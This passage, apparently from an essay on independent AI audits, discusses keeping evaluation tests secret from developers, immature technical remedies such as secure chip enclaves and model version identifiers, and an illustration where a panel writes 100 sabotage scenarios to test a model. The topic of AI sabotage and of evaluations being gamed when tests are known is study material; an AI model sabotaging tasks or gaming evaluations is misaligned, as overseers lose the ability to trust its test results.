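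The technical remedies are immature. Cryptographers can prove some facts about a model without revealing it, but their work on AI audits has concentrated on protecting the developer. Secure areas on a computer chip could in principle protect both sides, but in one early demonstration they could run only standard benchmarks, and the evaluator had to be told the model's architecture. Using a neutral intermediary who sees everything would require no new technology, though developers would have to give up some control. Giving each version of a model a unique identifier would be simpler, and would let outsiders tell whether the tested version was the released one.

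Developers can reasonably object that secret tests limit how much they can help evaluators. After an early evaluation by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said it could have helped the team find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the team's methods. Bucknall and colleagues answer that better access to the model could give evaluators much of the same benefit, even if they sometimes had to rediscover what the company already knew.

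Secret tests also conflict with Cotra's wish for open methods, but mainly before the ruling. In the illustration, the panel's staff could write the 100 acts of sabotage themselves and run them without showing the developer. They could then let the developer's engineers suggest harder ones for a second round, and report the two scores separately. After the ruling, they could publish most of the tests and write new ones for the next run.
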